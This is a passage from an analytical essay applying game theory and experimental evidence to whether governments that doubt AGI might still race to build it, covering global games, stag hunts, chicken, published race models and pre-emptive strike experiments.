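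Their game continues until one side attacks, so the predatory motive depends on how an attack compares with the whole value of lasting peace. If lasting restraint were worth 15 to each government instead of 0, the predatory motive would fall to −35, and restraint could last at the original cost of 30.

They then ask what happens when both sides acquire more weapons. If payoffs are common knowledge, weapons always make peace easier to keep, because they make even a successful surprise attack more damaging to the attacker. Under strategic risk, weapons can also make it much worse to be the victim, which increases the pre-emptive motive. Anything that made an AGI race more damaging to both sides would have the same two effects. Suppose it raised the loss from racing from 30 to 35 and the loss from being left behind from 60 to 90. The predatory motive would fall from −20 to −25, but the pre-emptive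 motive would rise from 30 to 55. To hold back, each government would have to be 69% sure that its rival would not race, instead of 60%.

The effect reverses when weapons become destructive enough. If both sides lost 100 in any race, whoever started it, neither would gain from pre-emption and restraint would be safe. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this is why nuclear weapons seem to have deterred war between the superpowers while semi-automatic guns have fuelled civil wars in Africa. A technology that gives a large but incomplete advantage to whoever moves first is more like semi-automatic guns than nuclear weapons.

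Unequal strength can also help. When the two sides differ, restraint can survive if the product of what each would lose by racing alone exceeds the product of what each would gain by pre-empting. With equal sides in the running example, 20 × 20 is less than 30 × 30, so restraint fails. Suppose A becomes much stronger, so that it would lose only 10 by racing alone and gain only 5 by pre-empting, while B's payoffs stay the same. Then 10 × 20 is more than 5 × 30, and restraint can survive because A has little to fear. B must still be strong enough to make racing alone unprofitable for A, or A would race.

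### Does anyone reason this far?

No cabinet will reason as far as condition 27. This matters more here than it did for Baliga and Sjöström's spiral, because under reading (b) the first several steps give no reason to race. A government that is certain both that no prize is near and that its rival is certain of this has a reading above 2, and in the running example it cannot find a reason to race before condition 15. If it checked only conditions 0 to 9 and assumed the best about the rest, it would race only with a reading below 1. But a government with a reading below 1 is not certain that no prize is near, so races under reading (b) would disappear.

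But the number of steps depends on the payoffs. If the loss from being left behind were 210, each government would have to be 90% sure of its rival, and each condition would add 0.8 to the required reading instead of 0.2. A government with a reading of 2.1 would then fail condition 3. Officials who think being left behind would be close to fatal might well reason as far as condition 3.

Morris and Shin reply that players don't need to work through the levels. A player who does not know what the other will do can assume that either action is equally likely and choose the best response. In symmetric games with two actions, this leads to the same choice as the full chain of reasoning. Experiments can test whether people behave this way. In the running example, a government that follows this rule races. But a government that knows its rival does not expect AGI soon may see no reason to assume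 even odds, and if it thinks the rival is even 60% likely to hold back, it can hold back too.

Acharya and Ramsay instead view the uncertainty at high levels as "a metaphor for the deep fears, suspicions, and doubts" that leaders have about their counterparts and about how those counterparts see them. This makes the model easier to believe but weakens it as an argument about reading (b). A leader who suspects that the rival's professed doubts about AGI are insincere has a doubt at the second level, which is reading (a). A leader who suspects that the rival misjudges him has a doubt at the third level, like the governments with the stolen forecasts. Strong enough doubts of either kind can start a race without a chain of 27 conditions.

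### What both sides can see

Governments also share a great deal of information, whereas the theorem assumes that they begin with none. Suppose instead that both initially estimate the distance to the prize at about 9, with a typical error of 3, and that this is common knowledge. Each then gets a private reading with a typical error of 1. A government with a reading of 1 will suspect that the reading is too alarming, so it will estimate the true distance at 1.8 and see only a 28% chance that its rival's reading is lower than its own. That is below the 40% needed to make it race, so it can hold back if governments with more reassuring readings do, and fear cannot spread past it to them.

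If private readings become ten times as accurate, the government trusts its own much more. It now sees a 47% chance that the rival's reading is lower, so fear spreads past it and eventually reaches everyone. In this model, better secret intelligence about how close AGI is makes the race harder to avoid, unless public information also improves.

Morris and Shin prove more generally that there is a single outcome when private information is accurate enough compared with public information, and that several outcomes are possible otherwise. Angeletos and Lian (2016), in *Incomplete Information in Macroeconomics*, add that market prices can act as public signals and bring players' beliefs close enough together for several outcomes to remain possible. Published research, model releases and company valuations could do the same for governments watching AI. A race between two governments that both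 doubt AGI is near would then be one of several possible outcomes, as under reading (c).

Alarming public information could cause a race. In a version of the global game where private signals are far more accurate than the public one, a bad enough public signal makes every player choose the cautious action, which here is racing, even when their private signals favour cooperation. Each player gives the public signal extra weight because the others have seen it too. Two governments could therefore race because of public alarm, even if their own experts are calm and neither government shares that alarm.

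### Which doubt is at the end of the chain?

The most far-reaching objection comes from *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007). An action is rationalizable if a player who assumes that everyone reasons well could have grounds for choosing it. In the stag hunt, both racing and restraint are rationalizable. Weinstein and Yildiz proved that when a player has several rationalizable actions, a suitable change to beliefs at very high levels can make any one of them the only rationalizable action. Their proof assumes that every action is dominant under some possible payoffs.

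They illustrate this with a mirror image of the e-mail game. In the AGI version, the two governments initially fear that racing might be ruinous, rather than that the prize might be near. Suppose racing might cost 70, perhaps because AGI could escape its makers' control. At that cost, a government would rather be left behind than race. A learns that the cost is really 30, and the computers exchange messages as before, but half the messages now get lost. If B has heard nothing, it thinks racing is probably ruinous, so it holds back. If A has had no reply, it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that B has heard nothing and will hold back. That is more than the required 60%, so A holds back too. The same reasoning then applies at each later step, so both governments hold back however many messages get through.

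With half the messages lost, everyone still races in the original game. The two games have the same payoffs in the true state, and after a dozen messages both governments know those payoffs, know that the other knows them, and so on for about a dozen levels. Even an analyst who knew all this could not predict whether they would race without knowing which fear began the chain of beliefs.

The racing outcome is somewhat more robust than the one in which both governments hold back. In both e-mail games, the governments start with a 50% chance that the feared state is the true one. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that Kajii and Morris reached a different conclusion by requiring the feared state to be unlikely from the start. Under that requirement, fear of an unlikely state can still force players into the risk-dominant action, but not into the other one. In the running example, fear of a small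 chance that the prize is near could force both governments to race, but fear of an equally small chance that racing is ruinous could not force them to hold back. Penta (2013) objects that Weinstein and Yildiz relax all common-knowledge assumptions about payoffs, which is often an unnecessarily demanding test. The test is less far-fetched for AGI, since people do argue both that the prize is near and that racing for it would be ruinous.

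In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (2007; published in 2016 with Yildiz as a co-author), Morris and Shin respond to this and similar criticisms by arguing that nobody needs to take the noisy signals literally. A single outcome results from a pattern in how players compare themselves with others. In the simplest such pattern, each player considers itself typical, whatever it has seen. Each government would then think its rival is about as likely to be more worried about AGI than it is as less worried, however calm it is itself. No theorem can establish that governments actually believe this. A government that is sure its rival is calmer has no reason to race under reading (b), even if it cannot rule out a misunderstanding many levels up in their beliefs about each other's beliefs.

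## Why would a government that doubts AGI fear a rival's pursuit of it?

A conditional type races only because L, the loss from being left behind, is larger than c, the cost of racing. The running example sets L at 60 and c at 30. But if the decisive prize is an illusion, a rival that chases it is wasting its money, and a government that sees this should be happy to let it. If L were only 20, a government certain that its rival would race would still hold back, since it would lose 20 by holding back and 30 by racing, so it would have no reason to care what the rival believed.

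There are good arguments for a small L. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that competition in AI has no finish line, and that knowledge leaks so fast that a leader's progress often speeds up its competitors. They think a lead could last only if the leader used it to conquer or permanently disable the other side. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. A rival's pursuit of AGI could even be good news, because it might hurt the rival. A commentary in Asia Times warns that the United States could win on speculative breakthroughs but fall behind in using AI in practice, and Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) reports a similar argument by two analysts.

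A reply has to explain why L would be above 30 without also raising G, the gain from racing alone, above 30. This is hard because most reasons to fear a rival's AI are also reasons to want the same AI. If both L and G are above 30, beliefs about the rival no longer matter.

### Gains short of AGI

A rival that fails to build AGI can still end up with more data centres, more engineers and better military AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prepare for an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled forces whatever course AGI takes.

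For governments that doubt AGI, these ordinary gains can matter more than the prize. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, models a race in rounds. In any round where AGI doesn't arrive, both countries collect a return on ordinary progress. If both have been holding back, a country deciding whether to race has to compare two amounts. One is the extra it would gain by racing if AGI arrived, multiplied by the odds of that happening in that round. The other is any ordinary return it would give up by racing. At a 2% chance the odds are 1 to 49, so an extra gain of 98 from racing is offset if restraint brings an ordinary return just 2 higher. But if racing brings the higher ordinary return, doubters may race for that reason alone, without any theory about each other.

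Ordinary gains also tend to be symmetrical. If a government would lose 40 from a rival's build-up, it should gain about as much from its own. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) explains why the loss might still be larger. In its model, two sides contest a territory, and each additional piece is worth less than the one before, so losing a piece hurts more than gaining an equal piece helps. If the value of a share rises with its square root, for example, a side that holds half the territory would lose 2.4 times as much by losing everything as it would gain by taking the rest. In the running example, however, L is six times G. Ordinary gains can plausibly account for part of the 60, say 20, but something else has to account for the rest.

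### A small chance of a huge loss

A government can doubt AGI without ruling it out. Suppose it sees a 2% chance that a country racing alone would win the decisive prize. If the rival won it, the government would lose 2,000, perhaps because it would lose its independence. Two percent of 2,000 is 40, and adding the 20 from ordinary gains makes L 60. Winning the prize would be worth only 500 to the government, because a government content with its position has less to gain from dominating others than to lose from being dominated. Two percent of 500 is 10, so G is 10, and the government would not race alone. A 2% chance is therefore enough to produce the payoffs in the running example.

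The result is sensitive to that figure.

| Chance of the prize | L | G | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0 | None (never races) |
| 1% | 40 | 5 | 29% |
| 2% | 60 | 10 | 60% |
| 4% | 100 | 20 | 88% |
| 6% | 140 | 30 | 100% |
| 8% | 180 | 40 | Races in any case |

With these stakes, a government is a conditional type only if it puts the chance of AGI between 0.5% and 6%. Below that range it never races. Above it, the government behaves as a believer, although most people would say that someone who gives AGI an 8% chance doubts it. If winning were also worth 2,000, the range would shrink to between 0.5% and 1.5%. If the 20 in ordinary losses were then removed too, the range would disappear, because L and G would always be equal.

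The example also leaves out any ordinary gain from racing alone. A gain of 10 would raise G to 20 and the required confidence to 75%. A gain of 20 would raise the required confidence to 100%. So the argument is strongest for a government that cares much more about not losing than about winning.

No official could defend an estimate of 2% over one of 0.4% or 7%, but the three lead to different policies. A small probability multiplied by a huge loss can also justify almost any policy, including restraint if a crash programme might end in disaster. Still, governments do insure against unlikely catastrophes, and this is the simplest reason for a doubter to have payoffs like those in the stag hunt. On this account, beliefs about the rival aren't enough to sustain a race, because a government that was sure there was no prize would have an L of 20 and would stay out.

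### What the rival's belief reveals

A's 2% estimate could also rise. If a well-informed rival expects AGI, it may know something A doesn't. Soviet officials reasoned this way about the American space shuttle before they built their own, Buran. Suppose A learns that B's leaders expect AGI, and thinks they would be three times as likely to expect it if it were near as if it were not. A's estimate should then rise from 2% to 5.8%, and A would hold back only if it were 99% sure of B's restraint. If A thought they would be four times as likely, its estimate would rise to 7.5%, and it would race however sure it was of B's restraint.

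Some of a rival's actions reveal more than others. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes an earlier model by Choi of a two-stage race in which nobody knows how hard the first stage is. When one firm completes it, the other learns that the task is probably easier than it feared. In an example from Arbel and Tokson, OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

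Those were successes, which fear alone cannot produce. A budget is weaker evidence, because a government can fund a programme out of fear. If B would have started a crash programme whether or not it knew anything, the programme is no evidence about AGI, and A's estimate should stay at 2%. In Baliga and Sjöström's spiral, every possible government ends up racing, so seeing a government race gives its rival no information. Two governments that overlook this can both come to believe sincerely in AGI without ever having had any evidence. A builds because it fears B, B takes the building as a sign that A knows something and builds too, and A takes B's programme as confirmation of its fear.

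Sometimes the rival does know more. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes a delay between when a company develops something internally and when its competitor can see it. Similarly, a government with access to its own companies' unreleased models may have good reasons for its forecast that a foreign government cannot check. This makes it hard for a government that doubts AGI to dismiss its rival's belief, even when the rival is only afraid.

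### What a mistaken believer might do

A rival that is wrong about AGI can still do harm by acting on its mistake. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance in AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a state might attack data centres and chip factories, hoping the war would stay limited, if it thought an adversary's superintelligence project (AI far beyond people at nearly all cognitive tasks) would cancel its own nuclear deterrent. Because the attacker only has to believe in the threat, a government that had built large data centres for ordinary purposes could be attacked over an AGI project it did not have. How serious this danger is remains disputed. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat of sabotage is not credible, because neither side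 could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

So A has reason to fear B's beliefs even if it doubts AGI, but not necessarily reason to race. If B attacks whatever looks like a bid for dominance, racing makes A a more likely target, so the danger raises c at least as much as L. Frelinger and Mueller propose an alternative that looks better, which is to make one's own AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter the rival's.

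Racing helps only if it reduces the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes one such case. A government that thinks its rival is less careful gains by getting AGI first, because this keeps the rival's more dangerous AGI from being deployed. Tan calls this gain the saviour premium and calculates it as the harm from a disaster multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of keeping AGI safe. For a government that doubts AGI, we also have to multiply by the chance of AGI. If that chance is 2%, the harm is 10,000 and the difference is ten percentage points, the premium is 20. The premium raises L but not G, because a rival that holds back endangers nobody. It can therefore give a doubter a reason to fear a rival's pursuit of AGI, although it too vanishes if the chance of AGI is zero.

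### Pressure at home

A leader who gives AGI no chance may still lose office for falling behind. Arbel and Tokson quote the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer: "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". Suppose a leader who was left behind would lose 40 in support at home, on top of the 20 in ordinary losses. L is 60 again, but G is now zero, and the leader has to be 50% sure of the rival's restraint. Political punishment can therefore make a conditional type of even a leader who is certain AGI is impossible.

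Domestic politics raises L if voters object only when the rival races and their own government does not, but lowers c if voters reward toughness whatever the rival does. Baliga and Sjöström count "looking tough" to a domestic audience among the benefits that can reduce the cost of challenging an opponent. If looking tough were worth more than 30, this leader would race even if everyone knew the rival was holding back, and would be using the rival only as an excuse.

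### Which game is the AGI race?

In these cases, a government is reluctant to race because it doubts that there is much to win. In most published models of the AGI race, by contrast, the players take AGI seriously and hesitate because it might ruin everyone.

Besides those by Abraham and colleagues and by Tan, three works directly address what kind of game the race is. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and adds complications. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. A forum post titled *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues for that claim.

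| Model | The prize | The game | Can beliefs about the rival's beliefs change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | AGI is certain, and one country gets it first | Prisoner's dilemma if the first-mover advantage exceeds the shared risk, otherwise a stag hunt | Only in the stag hunt |
| Root | Breakthroughs may bring "wonder weapons" | Prisoner's dilemma, with cooperation possible once shared risks are large | Not in the prisoner's dilemma |
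| Tan | The first to deploy takes nearly everything | A race to deploy first | No, since the rival is already racing |
| Roussel and colleagues | Feasibility is uncertain, and the winner's advantage can be small or total | Four different games | Only in the stag hunt |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | The winner gains as much as the loser loses | Prisoner's dilemma if the risk of doom is low, otherwise a stag hunt | Only in the stag hunt |

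Because higher-order beliefs make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, the question for each model is what turns the dilemma into something else.

In the single-round game of Abraham and colleagues, a government that doubts AGI would still fear a rival's pursuit of it because both countries are at risk as soon as either one races. In the terms used here, a country that holds back while its rival races loses L = G + c, where G is the advantage from racing alone and c is the shared risk. With G = 10 and c = 30, L is 40. Each country then holds back if it is at least 33% confident that the other will, compared with 60% in the running example. If c were below 10, both would race whatever they expected the other to do.

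The forum post reaches the same structure in a different way. It defines c as the chance that the winner loses control of its AI multiplied by the cost of doom, and G as the value of winning multiplied by the chance that control holds. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the risk of losing control passes 10%, and the post concludes that an agreement is feasible above that level. But the confidence each side needs is G/c, which is almost 100% when the risk is just above 10%, 63% when it is 15%, and 44% when it is 20%. An agreement can therefore be an equilibrium at risk levels well below those at which either side would be wise to rely on it. The post does describe verification and assurance as the hard part.

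Both stag hunts also depend on the second racer adding no risk. Suppose instead that each racer adds 30. With G = 10, racing then leaves a country 20 worse off whether or not its rival races, so neither races, whatever it expects the other to do. With G = 40, racing leaves a country 10 better off in both cases, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Abraham and colleagues list this kind of change as future work. The forum author accepts in the comments that restraint might be the only equilibrium over a range of high risks if a loser's AI could also cause doom.

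Tan reaches the most pessimistic conclusion, that no disaster is large enough to stop the race. Suppose AGI is worth 80 to whoever deploys it first, deploying it costs 30, and there is a 50% chance of a disaster that does 100 in damage to each side. Deploying first is worth 40 − 50 − 30 = −40 and coming second is worth −50, so each side deploys even though it expects a loss. If the disaster did 1,000 in damage, the figures would be −490 and −500, still a difference of 10. The damage cancels out because both sides suffer it whoever deploys first.

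But the disaster cancels out only if the rival is certain to deploy, and Tan acknowledges that his model treats the opponent's acceleration as the default. If neither side ever deployed, each would get 0. A government should therefore wait if it sees more than a 20% chance that its rival will never deploy. With a disaster of 1,000, that threshold falls to 2%. So when a government doubts that its rival will deploy, a bigger disaster does give it more reason to wait, and each side's beliefs about the other matter a great deal.

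Roussel and colleagues cover the widest range of games. If losing control would be harmful enough, both states pause whatever the other does. If it would do little harm, both race, especially when they are about equally advanced. In between, the game is either a stag hunt, which they call Trust, or one in which the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it. They find that uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible widens the range in which pausing is rational, which is encouraging if both states doubt AGI. However, both states in their model face the same uncertainty. They stress that states act on their perception of the risk, but they do not model what each state thinks the other perceives.

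Root finds that wonder weapons, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike each strengthen the motives to compete. Balsgaard found the opposite effect for repetition in the Baliga-Sjöström game. Cooperation becomes possible only in Root's last version, where risks such as misuse and misalignment accumulate for both sides. That is also the only version in which one side's expectations of the other could matter.

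None of these covers two governments that doubt AGI but are unsure of each other's beliefs. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and perceptions, and leave private information and differing perceptions to later research. Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma, in which states race only if they believe others will, but they assume that both sides understand what superintelligence would mean. They add that a state without that understanding would have no motive to race, which is the same point as the harmless-illusion objection.

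A few models come closer. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), one state has private information about whether it would use a decisive advantage against the other, but not about whether it expects to get one. In one equilibrium of *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm races forever because it expects the other never to stop and receives no signal that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of risk, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, so expectations could determine which one occurs. They think their results for companies might also apply to the United States and China.

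### When the expectation of a race restrains

In the running example, L is larger than G, so the two governments' choices are strategic complements. If L were smaller than G, they would be strategic substitutes, and a rival's racing would make one's own less attractive. The security measure in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* falls between the two because extra capability is worth the same whatever the rival does, so beliefs about the rival cannot affect the decision to race.

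When actions are substitutes, fear discourages racing. Suppose G is 60, L is 10 and c is 30. Racing alone is now worth 30, mutual racing −30, and holding back while the rival races −10. In this game of chicken, a government races only if it is at least 40% sure that its rival will hold back. A rumour that the rival expects AGI and is about to race would make the government back down. As Baliga and Sjöström put it, aggression comes from fear when actions are complements and from a lack of fear when they are substitutes.

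It is unclear which of the two applies to AGI. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, actions are complements only if the cost of conflict is low, the first-mover advantage is large, and each additional piece of territory is worth less the more a side already has. If the territory is largely indivisible, so that a small share is worth little, actions become substitutes. A decisive prize that only one side can win sounds indivisible, which would make actions substitutes. But Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, because in their model it requires that holding back improve a country's chance of being first. The example with the 2% chance produces complements only because it assumes losing the prize is four times as bad as winning it is good.

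A government that doubts AGI will rarely be playing chicken itself, since it would have to value racing alone at more than 30. But it may still give way to a racing rival if racing would prevent too little of its loss. The running example assumes that a government avoids the whole loss of 60 by racing too. If it were so far behind that racing would prevent only half the loss, it would spend 30 on racing and still lose 30, which is no better than holding back. If racing would prevent less than half, it should hold back even when it is certain that the rival will race. A leading rival that knew this would have nothing to fear from it, and would hold back if it were a conditional type too.

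How far apart the two sides are, and whether they know it, can therefore determine whether they race. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, find that when rivals learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart and harder if they are close. If the Asia Society is right that the best American and Chinese models are only two or three months apart, neither government has much reason to think it is too late to race.

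## Do people in experiments escalate out of fear of what the other side expects?

In the models, races begin when governments act against rivals they would rather leave alone. Experimenters can recreate that situation by making it unprofitable to attack a peaceful opponent, which removes greed as a motive. Many people still attack, and many spend heavily on weapons that would be unnecessary if nobody attacked.

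### Striking first with nothing to gain

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, gave each of two players 1,500 yen and a button. The first to press paid 100 yen, and the other lost 1,000 yen and any chance to hit back. If neither pressed within a minute, both kept their money. Almost half the players pressed the button, although doing so only wasted 100 yen if their partner didn't intend to press.

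Some strikers could have acted from spite, since a successful striker ended up with 1,400 yen and the victim with 500. To test this, the experimenters ran a version in which only one of the two players could press the button, so that player had nothing to fear. Only 1 of 26 pressed it, so fear seems to explain nearly all the strikes.

These payoffs make the game a stag hunt. If both players press and each is equally likely to be faster, each loses 550 yen on average. A player who cares only about money should press unless at least 82% sure that the partner will hold back. If about 4% of people are spiteful, as the one-sided version suggests, spite is too rare to justify a strike by itself (though with only 26 players, the true share could be much higher). The players who struck must have overestimated other people's spite or expected them to strike out of fear. Those who expected fear were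 right, and when half the players strike, anyone who wants to keep the money does better to strike too.

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes a repeat of the game in which 176 students at Hokkaido University faced a smaller possible loss. Each player had 1,000 yen and stood to lose 500, which lowers the required confidence to 67%. Only 19% pressed the button. This fits the idea that fear depends on the size of the possible loss, although a comparison between two separate experiments is weak evidence. The experimenters had also grouped the students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and the students struck members of their own group exactly as often as members of the other. This suggests that players feared their partner would press the button regardless of which group the partner belonged to, although taste in painting is a poor substitute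 for nationality.

Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, used a longer game in which two players built up earnings over many rounds. Either could "deactivate" the other at any time, which wiped out the victim's earnings, reduced their later income and made retaliation impossible. The researchers used four versions to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite, but a strong fear of it. In some conditions, up to 80% of players deactivated the other.

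This is close to reading (a), in which neither government expects AGI soon but each suspects the other might. The players defended themselves against a kind of opponent that hardly existed. But this took only one mistaken belief about other people, not a long chain of beliefs about beliefs.

Experiments in which students play for about nine dollars can show that fear without greed is enough to cause strikes, but not how often a government would strike. It is less clear that the finding about fear carries over to groups, such as governments. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) notes that earlier studies found that belonging to a group makes people greedier. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) reports that players in a group version of the game felt intense fear when they faced a possible threat, but that their pre-emptive behaviour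 did not change.

### Buying weapons for insurance

Strikes are closer to sabotage than to racing. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added an arms build-up to the game. They paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between A$1.70 and A$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one rocket for A$1. A strike cost A$1.50. If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost all past earnings and 90% of future ones. If the striker had fewer, only the striker suffered this loss, and if they had the same number, both did.

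Players gained nothing by buying rockets or by striking. If both cared only about money, and this was common knowledge, neither would ever buy a rocket.

| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spending on rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Each player sees the other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) | A$7.22 |
| Rockets are hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) | A$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | A$2.43 |
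| Half-rocket lead, and the players can trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | A$3.27 |

In the first two versions, players spent about 60% of the A$12 maximum. Asked why afterwards, 82% of the buyers said they wanted insurance or security, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to strike. But people may describe their own motives generously. When rockets were visible, one player gained a lead in 17 pairs, and the leader struck in 13 of them, so players who feared falling behind were usually right to.

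Hiding the rockets greatly reduced the number of strikes, because an attacker could no longer be sure of winning, but it did not reduce average spending. If governments behaved the same way, secrecy about AGI programmes might discourage sabotage without slowing the race.

Strikes were most likely when one player had a small lead. In the version with a half-rocket head start, 15 of the 21 strikes came when the players were half a rocket apart, and seven of the nine peaceful pairs had a gap of at least one and a half rockets. Exact equality kept the peace but was expensive. In 12 of the 29 pairs with visible rockets, both players bought a rocket in every round and neither struck.

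The game removes greed for the opponent's money as a motive, but it leaves motives other than fear. A player with a lead could strike to avoid paying for more rockets. Three players struck in the last round, when they had nothing left to fear, apparently out of spite.

### A direct test of the spiral

Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model, in which fear spreads from believers to governments with higher costs of racing. Each of the 160 players made a single choice between neutrally named options. The gain from racing alone was 5 and the loss from being left behind was 11. Each player had a 10% chance of a racing cost of 3, a 40% chance of 5.1, and a 50% chance of 9 in one version and 8 in another. A cost of 3 made racing the best choice whatever the opponent did.

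This last group could hold back in equilibrium when the cost was 9, but Khan expected fear to spread to everyone when it was 8. The players did not race significantly more often at the lower cost.

But the spiral was unlikely to appear in this design. Suppose a player with a cost of 8 expects the two lower-cost types to race and the others to hold back. Racing and restraint are then both worth −5.5, so the player has no reason to prefer racing. With a cost of 9, restraint is better by one point, or 50 pence. An effect this small would be hard to detect with 40 players in each version, so the result is weak evidence for or against the model.

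Khan also allowed some pairs to exchange messages before choosing. The thesis's abstract reports that this reduced racing, but a passage in the main chapter reports the opposite. In separate experiments, a third party recommended an action to the players. In some versions, more players then chose the aggressive option, but the increase was never significant. Khan suggests that players may have ignored the advice.

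### How many steps people take

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, tested whether players switch actions at the cutoff that global-game theory predicts, using a game modelled on speculative attacks against a currency. In some sessions all players saw the same information, and in others each received a private signal.

Players used cutoffs, and when the payoffs changed, the cutoffs moved in the direction the theory predicted. With private signals, the cutoffs were fairly close to the theoretical value. With common information, players took the risky but jointly better action somewhat more often than the global-game solution implies. Behaviour differed little between the two kinds of session and was about equally predictable in both, although the theory gives a single outcome only for private signals.

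In an AGI race, the risky but jointly better action is restraint. If governments leaned towards it as these players did, some would hold back at costs a little below the running example's cutoff of 35. It is unclear whether this tendency would be strong enough to prevent a race at a cost of 30. Having only two governments may help, since pairs in other coordination experiments have often reached the best joint outcome where groups of seven or more have failed.

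Morris and Shin's shortcut of assuming even odds leads to the same choices as reasoning through many levels of belief, so cutoffs close to the theoretical value do not show that anyone reasoned that way.

Guessing games give a better idea of how far people reason. In a game that Rosemarie Nagel studied in the 1990s, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50, so a player who thinks one step ahead picks 33. A player who expects everyone else to do that picks 22, and repeating the reasoning eventually leads to zero. First guesses clustered around one or two steps, and few players went beyond three. Guesses fell when the same people played again, but governments seldom have the chance to practice first.

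Three steps of reasoning are enough to produce some of the races described earlier, but far too few for others. In Baliga and Sjöström's spiral with a highest cost of 50, three steps raise a government's chance of racing to 60% if 20% of possible rivals are believers, but barely change it if only 2% are. Under reading (b), people who reason like the players in these experiments would never reach condition 15, the first that gives a reason to race in the running example.

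Limited reasoning can also make restraint harder. In the rocket game, the argument for buying no rockets has to start from the last round. Nobody should strike in round 13, because a strike costs money and gains nothing. So nobody needs a rocket in round 12, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Most players did not behave as if they had followed this reasoning. Even a player who had worked it out might have bought a rocket in case the opponent had not worked it out.

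### Fear of a stronger rival later on

A government may also fight because it expects its rival to become stronger, even if it is in no danger of attack now. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) studied this motive with 470 students in Nanjing. A rising player offered a declining player a share of 10 tokens in each of two stages, and the declining player could accept or fight for all 20. Fighting cost each side 5 tokens. The declining player had an 80% chance of winning in the first stage but only 30% in the second.

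Fighting at once was worth 11 tokens on average to the declining player. The rising player could offer at most 10 in the first stage and had no reason to offer anything in the second, once it was stronger. A declining player who cared only about money should therefore have fought, and 57% did. When the initial chance of winning was 70%, fighting was worth only 9 tokens, so a generous first offer could prevent it, and the share who fought fell to 41%.

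Promises about the second stage made no difference when the rising player could break them. When the computer enforced them, 44% fought. Letting the players chat before each round reduced the share who fought to 29%, even though nothing they said was binding. Players also fought less when fighting cost more, with 72% fighting at a cost of 1 token and 27% at 9 tokens.

Only the declining player could start a fight, so its motive could not be fear of attack. The motive was partly gain, because fighting paid more on average than any offer the rising player could credibly make. Both players knew exactly when the balance of power would shift and by how much. Two governments that doubt AGI expect no such shift, so the experiment is mainly evidence about governments that believe in it. It still gives a doubter some reason to worry about being mistaken for a rising power, because a rival that makes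 this mistake may attack early.

### Role-play about AI

In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, players represent the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Teams could keep their research secret, and in most games they deceived one another. In the few games where they agreed to slow down or develop advanced AI together, the facilitator could ask each team privately whether it was keeping the agreement. Usually at least one was not. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing.

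Suspicion in these games was therefore often correct. But the rules made transformative AI attainable and gave each team its own victory conditions, so the players had good reason to believe in it. The games cannot show what two sides that doubted it was attainable would do, and they don't measure what American and Chinese officials believe about each other. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, 7 in the United States and none at a listed location in China, so the Chinese team's moves probably reflect how outsiders imagine Beijing would act.

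The evidence is also informal. Three facilitators who had helped design the game drew the lessons from their own recollections, and only 17 games had written records. Many participants worked in AI or were training to, so their ideas were better informed than most students', but many also arrived already worried about a race.

### AI models as opponents

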